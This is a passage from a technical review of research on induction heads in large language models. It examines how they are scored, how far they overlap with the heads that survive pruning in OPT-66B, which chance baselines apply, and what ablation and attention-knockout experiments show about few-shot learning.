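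Their measure, the relation index, reuses most of the copying score. They considered only cases where the head's attention to the first word of a pair was more than 2.2 times its attention to any other token. Then they computed the same share as in step 4 above, but for the related word instead of the attended one. For the links between a verb and its subject or object, the best heads scored about 0.3. When they replaced the related word with an arbitrary one (the tenth token of the text), every head scored below 0.1. Each of seven semantic relations, such as "used for" and "part of", appeared in 5 to 15 heads.

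For those seven relations, the researchers replaced the names of things with single capital letters, because many names are several tokens long. Without the names, the heads couldn't use a stored association between, say, pens and writing, and had to get the relation from the rest of the text.

The name "semantic induction head" uses "induction head" loosely. The relation index doesn't require the current token to have occurred before, so a head can score high on it without prefix matching. A head that makes a related word more likely, instead of the attended one, also gets a low copying score. Ren and colleagues found that these heads emerge after roughly 4 billion training tokens, at about the same time as the model's ability to discover patterns in the examples in its prompt. Like the other evidence from timing, this is only a correlation.

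Another kind of head comes much closer to induction but copies whole words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied words that span several tokens, such as "windowpane", which may split into "window", "p" and "ane". When a text repeats "the windowpane" and the model has reached the second "the", an ordinary induction head attends to the earlier "window", the token after the first "the". They call this a token induction head. A concept induction head instead attends to "ane", because the last token of a word tends to hold the meaning of the whole word.

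To find concept induction heads, they measured what each head's output causes:

1. They built a prompt of random tokens followed by a multi-token name, and then repeated the random tokens and the first token of the name.
2. They made a corrupted copy in which different random tokens replaced everything in the first half, so the model had nothing to copy.
3. They ran the model on the corrupted prompt, but replaced one head's output, at the last random token before the name, with its output from the intact prompt.
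4. They measured how much this raised the probability of the *second* token of the name.

A head that carries only the next token shouldn't help much in predicting the one after it, so a rise in that later token's probability suggests that the head carries the whole name. To score token induction heads, Feucht and colleagues replaced the name with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token. They scored every head both ways in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and few heads ranked near the top on both measures.

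Then they mean-ablated the top heads of each kind in Llama-2-7b and gave it lists of ten words to copy or translate. Without the token induction heads, the model could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate words and copy English ones. Without the concept induction heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but literal copying was unaffected. With 32 token induction heads ablated, the model paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated word for word. For example, it turned "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" into "I have reread my comments on his lines".

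Two other models gave similar results, but the fourth, Pythia-6.9b, showed a less clean separation. Removing its token induction heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in this model because it was trained on much less text.

These results show a weakness of testing on random tokens. Random tokens rarely form words, so a head that specializes in copying words has little to copy. In Llama-2-7b, some concept induction heads scored up to 0.20 on prefix matching, which is below the cutoff for about the top 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B. A study that takes the top 3% by prefix matching could easily miss them, even though they seem to matter more for tasks that involve meaning.

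A head can also score well on random tokens but matter little on natural text. Llama-2-7b needed its token induction heads to copy nonsense, but it could copy lists of English words without them. In another test, Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of a single word from the middle. Llama-3.1-8B barely favored the word that had followed it the first time, despite a reported average induction score of more than 0.3. Most repeats in natural text are short and isolated, so natural text is more like this prompt than like a thousand tokens repeated in full.

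### Why later studies drop the copying score

Crosbie and Shutova use prefix matching alone because in OPT-66B, high copying scores also turn up in heads that matter little. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, make the same argument more explicitly: copying ability is distributed across nearly all heads, so it can't separate induction heads from the rest. They base this on Bansal and colleagues' result that the model's total copying score falls almost steadily as pruning proceeds. (They describe the pruning as following the copying scores, but it actually followed the importance scores.)

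This is a good reason not to use the copying score on its own. The definition requires both behaviors, so using prefix matching alone is justified only if heads with high prefix-matching scores also copy. Olsson and colleagues found that, in their models, heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, and that the link was strongest among the heads that scored highest on prefix matching. Dropping the copying score is therefore fairly safe for those highest-scoring heads. It is riskier for a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.3, and the translation head shows that exceptions exist even at 0.85.

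With only one test left, its exact definition matters more. Doan and colleagues first define prefix matching as attention to the token that should come next, but their procedure describes the attention each token places on its own previous occurrence. These targets are one position apart, so a head that always attends to the earlier copy of the current token would get a perfect score under the second description and zero under the first. This may only be loose wording, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code.

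### Behavior and mechanism

A prefix-matching score measures where a head attends on repeated random text, not whether the head affects the model's predictions. Feucht and colleagues measured both in Llama-2-7b and found a correlation of 0.63 between a head's prefix matching and its causal effect on the next random token, so prefix matching accounts for about 40% of the variation in that effect. For concept induction heads, the correlation between attention to the end of a word and causal effect was 0.44.

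Feucht and colleagues also adjusted the attention weights before computing these correlations. The value vector at an attention sink tends to be very short, so attention to it adds almost nothing to the output. They therefore multiplied each weight by the length of its value vector and rescaled the results to add up to one. Bansal and colleagues used unadjusted weights, so a head in OPT-66B that attends mostly to the first token can get a low score even if most of its output comes from a correct match.

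Two heads can also get the same score while finding their match in different ways. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a position-based route that does not need a previous-token head. An earlier head attends from the second A back to the first A and copies its *position*. The induction head then moves this position forward by one place and attends there, to B. The standard route also leads to B but depends on different earlier heads, so removing the previous-token heads might disable one kind of induction head and leave the other intact.

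Confirming the mechanism requires looking at the weights. Olsson and colleagues first measured how consistently each earlier head attends to the previous token. They then summed the eigenvalues of the matrix that a candidate head uses to compare the current token with what such a head has written. A large positive sum means that the candidate attends more to positions where the two tokens match. In small models, this measure agreed well with the prefix-matching score. But the researchers said they could not yet fully work out the mechanism in models with feed-forward networks, which include every large language model discussed here.

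Crosbie and Shutova call the heads they identify "behavioural induction heads" and note that confirming a true induction head would require verifying its mechanism. The same qualification applies to OPT-66B, where Bansal and colleagues describe the heads that can both match and copy as "plausible induction heads".

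## The overlap found in OPT-66B and what it shows

The argument for a small core starts from the premise that induction heads are unusually common among the heads that survive pruning. Bansal and colleagues support this for OPT-66B by comparing maps of the head scores by eye and measuring how much of the model's total prefix matching remains as pruning continues. They didn't report how many heads belong to both groups or give an overlap coefficient, so readers have to judge the size of the overlap from the colored maps and the shape of the prefix-matching curve.

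### Where the heads are

The maps are grids with one cell for each of the 4,608 heads, arranged by layer and colored by score. Only a small subset of heads has high prefix-matching scores, and these heads are in layers 31 and up. More heads have high copying scores, the vast majority in layers 41 and up. The heads important for the 14 tasks cluster in the intermediate layers, though Bansal and colleagues don't say where those layers begin and end.

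In OPT-66B, which has 64 layers, the heads with high prefix-matching scores are all past layer 30, in roughly the upper half of the model. The important heads are centered somewhat lower, in the intermediate layers, so the two groups can overlap only where those layers extend past layer 30.

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the prefix-matching and copying maps that a sparse set of heads can do both. This is plausible, but they don't list or count these heads. A head in layer 35, for example, could be good at prefix matching but poor at copying, since most of the strong copiers are in higher layers. All their overlap results are therefore for prefix matching or copying separately, not for heads that do both, as the definition of an induction head requires.

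### The retained-capacity curve

To go beyond comparing maps, Bansal and colleagues define the model's total capacity for prefix matching as the sum of all its heads' prefix-matching scores. They then remove heads in order of importance, least important first, and track the share of this total that remains:

*R*(*p*) = (sum of PM(*h*) over the heads left after pruning a share *p*) / (sum of PM(*h*) over all heads)

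If importance had nothing to do with prefix matching, removing any share of the heads would remove about the same share of the capacity, and the curve would be a straight diagonal line. A curve above the diagonal means that the remaining heads have a higher average score than the model as a whole. Dividing *R*(*p*) by the share of heads left gives the ratio of these two averages. For instance, if 30% of the heads were left and they held 45% of the capacity, their average score would be 1.5 times the model's.

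The actual curve starts well above the diagonal. Much of the prefix-matching capacity remains after 20% of the heads are removed, and the decline becomes steep only after about 40%. Bansal and colleagues reasonably conclude that unimportant heads also have low prefix-matching scores. This curve is the best evidence for the overlap in OPT-66B.

But OPT-66B's prefix-matching capacity starts to fall steeply well before the 70% pruning level that defines the surviving heads. Pruning from 40% to 60% removes about 922 heads and quickly reduces this capacity, yet average accuracy falls by only about one point. So the model can lose a good deal of its total prefix matching with almost no loss of accuracy on these tasks.

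This would count heavily against the idea of an induction-head core if the lost capacity came from the strongest induction heads. The curve can't tell us whether it did, because a sum over 4,608 heads can owe as much to thousands of tiny scores as to a few dozen large ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that OPT-66B has 92 induction heads (2% of the total) with an average score of 0.60, and that the other 4,516 heads average 0.02. The induction heads then contribute about 55 to the total and the rest contribute about 90. Suppose also that 60% of the total, or about 87, is left after 70% of the heads are gone. At least two very different outcomes fit:

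| | All induction heads survive | Half of them survive |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving induction heads | 92 | 46 |
| Their share of the remaining 87 | 55 | 28 |
| Other surviving heads | 1,290 | 1,336 |
| Average score of those other heads | 0.025 | 0.045 |

The curve has the same height in both outcomes, although pruning removes none of the induction heads in one and 46 in the other. Distinguishing the two outcomes requires knowing which individual heads survive.

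The curve also depends on the common ranking, which is an average over 14 tasks. With five examples, its correlation with the tasks' own rankings is between 0.26 and 0.43, about the same as the correlation between two individual tasks. This is odd because an average would normally resemble each task more closely than the tasks resemble one another. Bansal and colleagues don't comment on this, and the cause isn't clear. However, they also drew separate curves from each task's own ranking, which don't depend on the average.

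### Copying falls from the start

The total copying score, calculated the same way, follows a very different curve, falling quickly and steadily from the first heads removed, regardless of the number of examples. Bansal and colleagues conclude that even unimportant heads have a non-trivial capacity to copy.

The nearly straight decline in the total shows that a head's copying score is a poor predictor of its importance. It doesn't establish the stronger claim by Doan and colleagues that nearly all heads copy, because the total would also fall in a nearly straight line if a few hundred strong copiers were scattered at random through the importance ranking and no other head could copy at all. The heat map suggests that copying is somewhat concentrated, since most of the high scores are in the top 24 layers.

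Part of the difference between the two curves may come from the copying score, which doesn't measure the size of a head's effect. Heads with little influence on the model's predictions can add as much to the total copying score as influential ones, but they are likely to get low importance scores and be pruned first. Weighting each head by the size of its output might make the copying curve fall more slowly at the start, but nobody has published a weighted curve for OPT-66B.

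The copying curve does not clearly support the overlap claim. An induction head has to both match and copy, and only matching is clearly associated with importance.

### Differences between prompts and tasks

Bansal and colleagues also found that heads important with one or five solved examples generally have higher prefix-matching scores than heads important with no examples. One would expect this if induction heads help a model learn from examples.

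Induction heads may also score higher with more solved examples simply because the examples repeat the same layout, such as a label before each question and another before each answer. This repetition gives an induction head many more matches. In a prompt with few repeats, the head does almost nothing, so its importance score should be low. Its score would then rise with the number of examples even if it only helped the model reproduce the layout. One could test this by adding solved examples from an unrelated task in the same layout. If the induction heads' importance rose just as much, the layout would be the likelier cause.

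The zero-shot curve also stays high at first, although zero-shot prompts have no examples to learn from. Some of the overlap must therefore come from whatever else these heads do when OPT-66B processes a question and selects an answer.

The results also vary by task. When the researchers pruned heads by each task's own ranking, prefix-matching capacity at first fell more slowly for HellaSwag (common sense) and ReCoRD than for OpenBookQA (science questions). OPT-66B is also more accurate on HellaSwag and ReCoRD than on OpenBookQA. Bansal and colleagues take the different rates of decline to mean that some tasks rely on induction heads more than others.

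If a task's importance scores were mostly noise, the same pattern would appear, because pruning would remove heads nearly at random and the curve would move toward the diagonal, whatever the task relied on. Noise is a plausible explanation for a task with low accuracy, but it can't fully explain the result for OpenBookQA. With five examples, OpenBookQA's ranking has correlations of 0.45 or 0.46 with those of BoolQ, COPA, WiC and WSC, which are among the highest between any two tasks, whereas a purely random ranking wouldn't correlate with any of them.

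Text length may also matter. The answer to a ReCoRD question is a name that appears in its long passage, so finding and copying earlier text could help directly. OpenBookQA's questions are short, so there is much less earlier text to match.

### What Bansal and colleagues claim

Bansal and colleagues write in their introduction that induction heads overlap with the important heads "to varying degrees" and are not the only heads capable of sophisticated behavior. Their abstract says only that the two groups overlap, which may be why the result often sounds stronger than it is. Crosbie and Shutova, who built on this work, also qualify the result, describing it as "some degree of overlap".

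The paper's main conclusion is that some induction heads can do more than literal matching and copying. The argument is that the 14 tasks are hard enough to require more than this from any head that is important for them, and some induction heads are important for them.

The first step is weak because a hard task can have easy parts. A head that only finds an earlier mention of a name and copies it could be important for answering a difficult question about a passage, while other heads and the feed-forward networks do the difficult part. To show that an induction head does something more sophisticated, researchers need to look at what it does on the task itself, as Olsson and colleagues did with their translation head.

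The conference version adds a limitations section, where Bansal and colleagues describe their evidence as correlation and overlap. They do not claim that a head that learns induction will later acquire more sophisticated abilities. They also say they don't fully understand why most heads seem unimportant, or why the important ones overlap across tasks. Induction heads and important heads could overlap because some third property, such as carrying a function vector, tends to accompany both high prefix-matching scores and importance.

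### Most induction heads surviving is not most survivors being induction heads

"The surviving heads overlap with the induction heads" can mean either that most induction heads survive pruning or that most surviving heads are induction heads. If surviving heads greatly outnumber induction heads, the first can be true while the second is false.

The difference is large in OPT-66B, where pruning 70% of the heads leaves 1,382. The table below applies the usual cutoffs of 1% to 3% for induction heads. The example is hypothetical because Bansal and colleagues don't use a cutoff, but the arithmetic holds for any sets of these sizes.

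| Heads counted as induction heads | Shared with survivors by chance | Share of survivors if every one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 46 (1%) | 14 | 3.3% |
| 92 (2%) | 28 | 6.7% |
| 138 (3%) | 41 | 10.0% |

Because 30% of all heads survive pruning, about 28 of the 92 induction heads would be expected to survive by chance. If all 92 survived, that would be more than three times the number expected by chance, but they would still make up less than 7% of the 1,382 surviving heads.

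For most survivors to be induction heads, at least 692 induction heads, or 15% of all heads in the model, would have to survive pruning. That is hard to reconcile with the heat map, where only a small subset of heads have high scores. So most of the heads that survive pruning in OPT-66B are almost certainly not induction heads. Induction heads may still survive more often than other heads, but that question remains open.

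An overlap percentage depends on which group you divide by when the groups differ in size. Yin and Steinhardt compare two types of head by dividing the number of shared heads by the number of induction heads. They take the top 2% of heads for both types, so dividing by the other group would give the same result. With 92 induction heads and 1,382 survivors, the two percentages would differ by a factor of 15.

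### A published overlap that is no larger than chance

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) have published the kind of number that is missing for OPT-66B, though for much smaller models and with a different method. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, they fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters on specific tasks and compared the induction heads with the heads that mattered for each task.

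The researchers used edge attribution patching to find the important heads. This method scores each connection between two components of a model by estimating how much the output would change if the connection carried a signal from a corrupted input. The corrupted inputs had a mask in place of the words that the task depends on, such as "tedious" in a negative film review. The researchers counted a head as important if it was at either end of one of the 400 highest-scoring connections. To find induction heads, they ran each model on 50 random tokens repeated twice and set the cutoff mainly by where the heads' ranked scores leveled off.

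Li and colleagues report the overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The highest value was 16.66%, for GPT-2 Small on CoQA, a set of questions about passages. They suggest that question answering may involve induction heads more than other tasks do because the answers come from the text.

They don't compare these values with chance, but the published group sizes make it possible. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads. On CoQA, 24 were induction heads and 109 were important, so chance predicts 24 × 109 / 144, or about 18 shared heads. A Jaccard index of 16.66% corresponds to 19. The same calculation for all six datasets gives:

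| Dataset | Induction heads | Important heads | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions) | 24 | 109 | 19 | 18.2 |
| SQuAD (questions) | 24 | 98 | 14 | 16.3 |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 26 | 101 | 10 | 18.2 |
| KDE4 (translation) | 24 | 99 | 9 | 16.5 |
| Tatoeba (translation) | 24 | 93 | 8 | 15.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 24 | 80 | 2 | 13.3 |

The largest overlap in the study is almost exactly what chance predicts for two groups of these sizes, and the smaller overlaps are below that. On SST-2, induction heads were far less likely than other heads to be important. The pattern is the same in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 heads and where the groups share 3 to 13 heads on datasets for which chance predicts 15 to 21. Induction heads are still more involved in question answering than in sentiment classification, but in GPT-2 Small this means they matter about as much as other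 heads for question answering and hardly at all for sentiment.

These results don't carry over to OPT-66B, because the models are small, the researchers had trained them on the tasks, and counting 109 of 144 heads as important is very generous. But they show that an overlap means little without a baseline. Someone who read only "16.66%" might well take it as evidence that induction heads matter.

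### The effect of layers

Comparing with randomly chosen heads from anywhere in the model isn't enough either, because both scores vary with depth. High prefix-matching scores in OPT-66B are confined to layers 31 and up, and important heads are also concentrated in certain layers. Two groups of heads concentrated in the same layers will share more members than expected by chance, even if prefix matching and importance are unrelated within each layer.

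If the 92 hypothetical induction heads were all in layers 31 to 64, along with 1,100 of the 1,382 survivors, 45% of the 2,448 heads in those layers would survive. About 41 of the 92 induction heads would then be expected to survive because of their location alone, compared with 28 if the survivors were spread evenly over the model.

The choice of random baseline matters because real counts would fall in the range where it changes the conclusion. If one drew 92 heads at random from the whole model, between about 19 and 36 of them would be survivors in 95% of draws. If one drew them only from layers 31 to 64, the range would be about 32 to 50. An overlap of 40 surviving induction heads would therefore be statistically significant against the first baseline but within the expected range for the second.

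Placement could also have the opposite effect. If the intermediate layers where important heads cluster lay mostly below layer 31, the upper 34 layers might contain only 600 survivors. Placement alone would then produce about 23 shared heads, and 40 would be impressive. Bansal and colleagues don't report how many survivors each layer has, so it isn't clear whether placement makes the overlap in OPT-66B look too large or too small. Placement may also help explain the low counts in GPT-2 Small, since Li and colleagues found that the important connections are concentrated in a few layers.

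### The statistic that would settle it

The right comparison is between induction heads and other heads in the same layers. If layer *l* has *i*ₗ induction heads and *s*ₗ survivors among its 72 heads, the number of shared heads expected from placement alone is

*E* = Σₗ *i*ₗ *s*ₗ / 72

For example, a layer with 6 induction heads and 36 survivors adds 3 to the sum. The enrichment is the observed number of shared heads divided by *E*. Premise 1 would hold if the enrichment were 2, meaning that induction heads survive twice as often as other heads in their layers, but it would fail if the enrichment were near 1, meaning that they survive no more often.

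One can test whether an enrichment could be due to chance by drawing many random sets of heads with the same number in each layer as the original set. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a careful version of this test for GPT-2 Small. The researchers drew 1,000 such sets. They drew all the heads for a layer together so that none was picked twice, and excluded the heads under test so that none ended up in its own control group. They used these sets to judge ablations, but the same sampling method would work for counting survivors.

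The number of random draws limits what such a test can show. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of a model that processes both images and text, first compared its sets of heads with 20 layer-matched random sets. A set that beats all 20 can't get a p-value below 1/21, about 0.05. The random sets also varied widely, so the researchers repeated two of the comparisons with 250 draws, which allows p-values down to 0.004. Each of those draws requires running the model with heads removed. For OPT-66B, 100,000 draws would take almost no computation, because counting survivors requires only a list of heads.

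It also matters which group one replaces with random heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a layer-matched control for a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. The group included more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so those layers didn't have enough other heads to replace them, and the control shared 222 heads with the group. The 1,382 survivors in OPT-66B could easily cause the same problem in the layers where they cluster. The 92 induction heads wouldn't, because they would average fewer than three per layer across the upper 34 layers.

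The remaining difficulty is choosing the cutoff. Three common definitions of an induction head (the top 1%, 2% or 3%) and three common rankings (for zero, one and five examples) give nine possible tests, and the best of nine will often look good by chance. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows how to correct for this. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, four heads that were critical for certain tasks were all among the top 38 of 192 heads at copying text, which would happen by chance with probability 0.0013. When the researchers shuffled the scores 10,000 times and each time took the best result from three kinds of score and three cutoffs, the probability rose to 0.013.

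Even the corrected figure covers only four of the five heads that ranked first or second in importance on one of the tasks. The fifth ranked 114th at copying. The shuffling also moved scores between layers, so it doesn't rule out an effect of layer placement. A better test for OPT-66B would shuffle the prefix-matching scores *within* each layer and try all nine combinations for each shuffle. Another option would be to compute the rank correlation between prefix matching and importance separately for each layer, which needs no cutoff.

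Bansal and colleagues computed both scores for every head and released their code, so anyone with the hardware to run a 66-billion-parameter model could calculate the missing number without a new kind of experiment.

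## What happens when induction heads are removed

To find out whether a model uses its induction heads, researchers have to disable them and see what the model can no longer do. Even an exact count of the overlap in OPT-66B couldn't show whether that model uses them. Crosbie and Shutova ran this kind of test with few-shot prompts in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked each model's heads by prefix-matching score and ablated the top 1% and the top 3%. The top 1% is about 10 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 of the 2,304 heads in InternLM2-20B, and the top 3% is about 31 and 69.

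The induction heads were disabled by mean ablation, which replaced their outputs with averages from 500 unrelated texts of 3,000 tokens each. As a control, the same number of random heads was disabled in each layer. The control was repeated with three random choices of heads and three choices of examples.

### Letter and word patterns

In the first group of tasks, a model must rely almost entirely on the examples. The repetition task labels a four-letter sequence "Foo" if it repeats a pair of letters (J E J E) and "Bar" if the letters are random. Two similar tasks use sequences like V H H H (recursion) and N F I F N (center-embedding). In the word tasks, the label depends on the words' categories. For example, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". A harder version has four labels.

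In the two-label word tasks, "mango monkey" never appeared as an example when the question was "mango shark", so the model couldn't find the answer by looking up "mango" and had to match categories.

Without examples, both models scored close to 50% on the two-label tasks, which is what guessing would give. The table shows accuracy (in percent) with 10 examples, or 20 for the four-label task.

| | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
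|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | | |
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| **InternLM2-20B** | | | | | |
| Repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

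On the repetition task, disabling about 10 induction heads out of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads eliminated 77% of its accuracy above guessing, while disabling random heads eliminated 13%. In InternLM2-20B, the losses were 39% for induction heads and 3% for random heads. The larger model lost less, but its size may not be the reason, because the two models also come from different developers and had different training.

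The number of heads that matter depends on the task. Removing 3% of heads instead of 1% made almost no difference to InternLM2-20B's performance on the repetition task, but it lowered accuracy on four-label word pairs from 67.9% to 41.3%. The effect of removing heads also depends on the number of examples. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B still classified word pairs almost perfectly after losing 1% of its heads, but with five, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.1%.

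Crosbie and Shutova also ran the experiment with zero ablation. Disabling the induction heads did about as much damage as before (59.5% on the repetition task for the top 1% in Llama-3-8B). But disabling 3% of random heads lowered the score by only 0.1 points, compared with 11.6 points in the table, probably because these random heads came from any layer except the last, instead of from the same layers as the induction heads. If so, other heads in the induction heads' layers also matter for this task, and a control without layer matching exaggerates how much more the induction heads matter than other heads.

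### Language tasks and the ICL benefit

Language tasks are harder to interpret because a model can often answer without examples. A drop in few-shot accuracy might come from general damage to its language ability. Crosbie and Shutova therefore calculated the *in-context learning (ICL) benefit*, which is accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none.

In one task, SUBJ, the model must say whether a sentence contains personal opinions. The intact Llama-3-8B scored 52.6% without examples and 74.7% with ten, a benefit of 22.1 points. Disabling the top 1% of induction heads barely changed the score without examples (52.7%) but lowered the score with ten to 60.7%, which reduced the benefit to 8.0 points.

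The published accuracies give these benefits for Llama-3-8B, in percentage points:

| Task | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ (opinions) | 22.1 | 8.0 | 19.5 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 10.2 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 10.2 | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 8.3 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
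| Average | 9.1 | 5.2 | 8.4 |

On average, disabling the induction heads eliminated 43% of the benefit of few-shot examples, while disabling random heads eliminated 8%. This supports premise 2, but the effect is weaker than in the paper's abstract, where the ablation is said to bring few-shot performance close to zero-shot performance. In Llama-3-8B, more than half of the average benefit remained. Even with 3% of the heads disabled, the benefit was still 4.2 points, compared with 7.1 points when the disabled heads were random.

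Crosbie and Shutova report changes in the benefit from examples as percentages of the original benefit, which can make small effects look large. The 113% reduction they give for SST-2, for instance, is a fall of 2.5 points. The benefit can also rise because the model gets worse at answering without examples. This happened on BoolQ, where the benefit nearly tripled when random heads were removed.

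The researchers then replaced meaningful labels like "Yes" and "No" with "Foo" and "Bar", so that the model could learn which label to use only from the examples. The difference was clearest on ETHOS, a hate-speech task. With the usual labels, disabling the top 1% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B barely changed ten-shot accuracy (80.2% to 79.8%). With "Foo" and "Bar", it lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 51.4%, while disabling random heads lowered it to 62.3%. So induction heads seem to matter most when the model has to learn from the prompt which label goes with which kind of input.

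The effect of removing induction heads also depends on the model. On sentiment classification with "Foo" and "Bar" as the labels, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 94.0% to 70.7%, while InternLM2-20B's went from 94.1% to 93.4%.

In all of these tasks, the correct answer is a label that also appears among the examples, unlike in abstractive tasks such as "ducks → quack". The experiments are therefore good evidence only that induction heads help with few-shot classification in these two models.

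### Blocking only the induction pattern

Crosbie and Shutova used attention knockout to test premise 3, that the damage comes from the loss of induction itself. This method blocks chosen connections between positions and leaves the rest of the head working.

The researchers blocked each token from attending to tokens that had directly followed an earlier token of the same kind. They did this by setting the attention score for each blocked connection to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. In the word tasks, for example, a furniture word could no longer attend to the professions that had followed earlier furniture words. The colon before the answer could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons. In the letter tasks, they blocked only the connections that involve labels, colons and line breaks.

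The connections were chosen partly by looking at individual heads. In the Llama-3-8B head with the highest prefix-matching score, the final colon attended mostly to earlier labels, especially the correct one. The last part of "grape" attended to words that had followed other fruits, which is the fuzzy matching that Olsson and colleagues proposed.

The next table compares the points of accuracy lost on prompts with ten examples when the researchers disabled the heads and when they only blocked the pattern.

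| | Heads disabled | Pattern blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition, top 1% | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, repetition, top 3% | 39.8 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs (two labels), top 3% | 30.0 | 17.2 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition, top 1% | 14.7 | 16.0 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition, top 3% | 15.6 | 26.9 |

On the repetition task, blocking the induction pattern in Llama-3-8B reduced accuracy 82% as much as disabling the heads did. This is stronger evidence than the ablation that the heads help through this pattern, because they kept their weights and could still attend everywhere else. If they had helped mainly in some other way, the model should have kept most of its accuracy.

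In the word-pair task, blocking the induction pattern in the top 3% of heads lowered performance only 57% as much as removing those heads. Much of what these heads contribute to the task may therefore not depend on the induction pattern.

In InternLM2-20B, blocking the induction pattern did more damage than disabling the heads, which the loss of induction alone can't explain. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign that the heads depend on their usual pattern. Another possible reason is that attention weights must add up to one. If a head puts 70% of its attention on tokens that are then blocked, the softmax scales the remaining 30% up to 100%, and the head may copy irrelevant tokens more than three times as strongly. A disabled head only adds its average output. Blocking the pattern can therefore introduce errors of its own, unless the spare attention goes to an attention sink.

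The experiment also lacks a control, because Crosbie and Shutova didn't block the same connections in random heads or an equal number of other connections in the same heads. A head that attends to earlier labels could be collecting information about the task instead of copying a label. Blocking the connection would stop both, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The researchers didn't try knockout on the language tasks.

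### Later ablations on copying tasks

Later studies removed induction heads from models working on tasks much closer to plain copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* used sequences in which the same token can be followed by different tokens. For instance, if a text mixes the chunks "b c a" and "c b a", "c" sometimes leads to "a" and sometimes to "b", so the model has to use the tokens before "c" to choose. As the first section noted, zeroing all induction heads reduced the two smaller Qwen2.5 models to chance, but not the 3-billion-parameter one.

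In all three models, some induction heads in later layers learned over the course of the sequence which successor to attend to, but those in earlier layers did not. The same difference appeared with a sentence that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco and then returns to the Alamo. At the final "San", a head in layer 19 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a head in layer 2 attended about equally to both.

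The researchers then disabled a previous-token head in layer 13 and measured the effect on an induction head in layer 14. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose the one from the right context. An induction head's contribution can therefore depend on other heads that would fail a prefix-matching test.

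Bajaj and colleagues disabled between 1 and 300 heads in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using their prompt of 500 random words followed by a repeat of one of them. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of the word that had followed the repeated word in the original list was 0.42% with one induction head disabled and 0.02% with 100 disabled. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 4.3% to 1.4%. Llama-3.1-8B never gave that word a much higher probability than other words, so disabling heads could not reduce the difference much.

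The decline was uneven. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, for example, the probability was lower with 40 heads disabled than with 80. Disabling heads only in the upper or lower half of a model had less effect than disabling the same number across the whole model, which suggests that the relevant heads are spread over many layers.

Disabling 100 random heads raised the probability of the next word in every model except the base version of Gemma. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some other heads normally work against this kind of recall. If they are right, using random ablation as the control exaggerates the effect of the induction heads. The drop in probability from the intact model is the safer measure. The random heads also weren't matched to the induction heads by layer.

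The same study includes a few-shot task in which each prompt had ten lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model had to supply the last copy. In Llama and Qwen, disabling induction heads hurt performance more than disabling random heads did. Mistral and Gemma didn't reliably learn the task even with no heads disabled.

The weakest effects come from *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, which tested six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The gain from repetition is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. The table shows the percentage of this gain that disappeared after mean-ablating the five heads with the highest induction scores, and after mean-ablating a larger group that contains most or all of those five. The larger group, identified from the model's weights, consists of heads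 that are well placed to pass information to one another.

| Model | Five induction heads | Group without them | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 |

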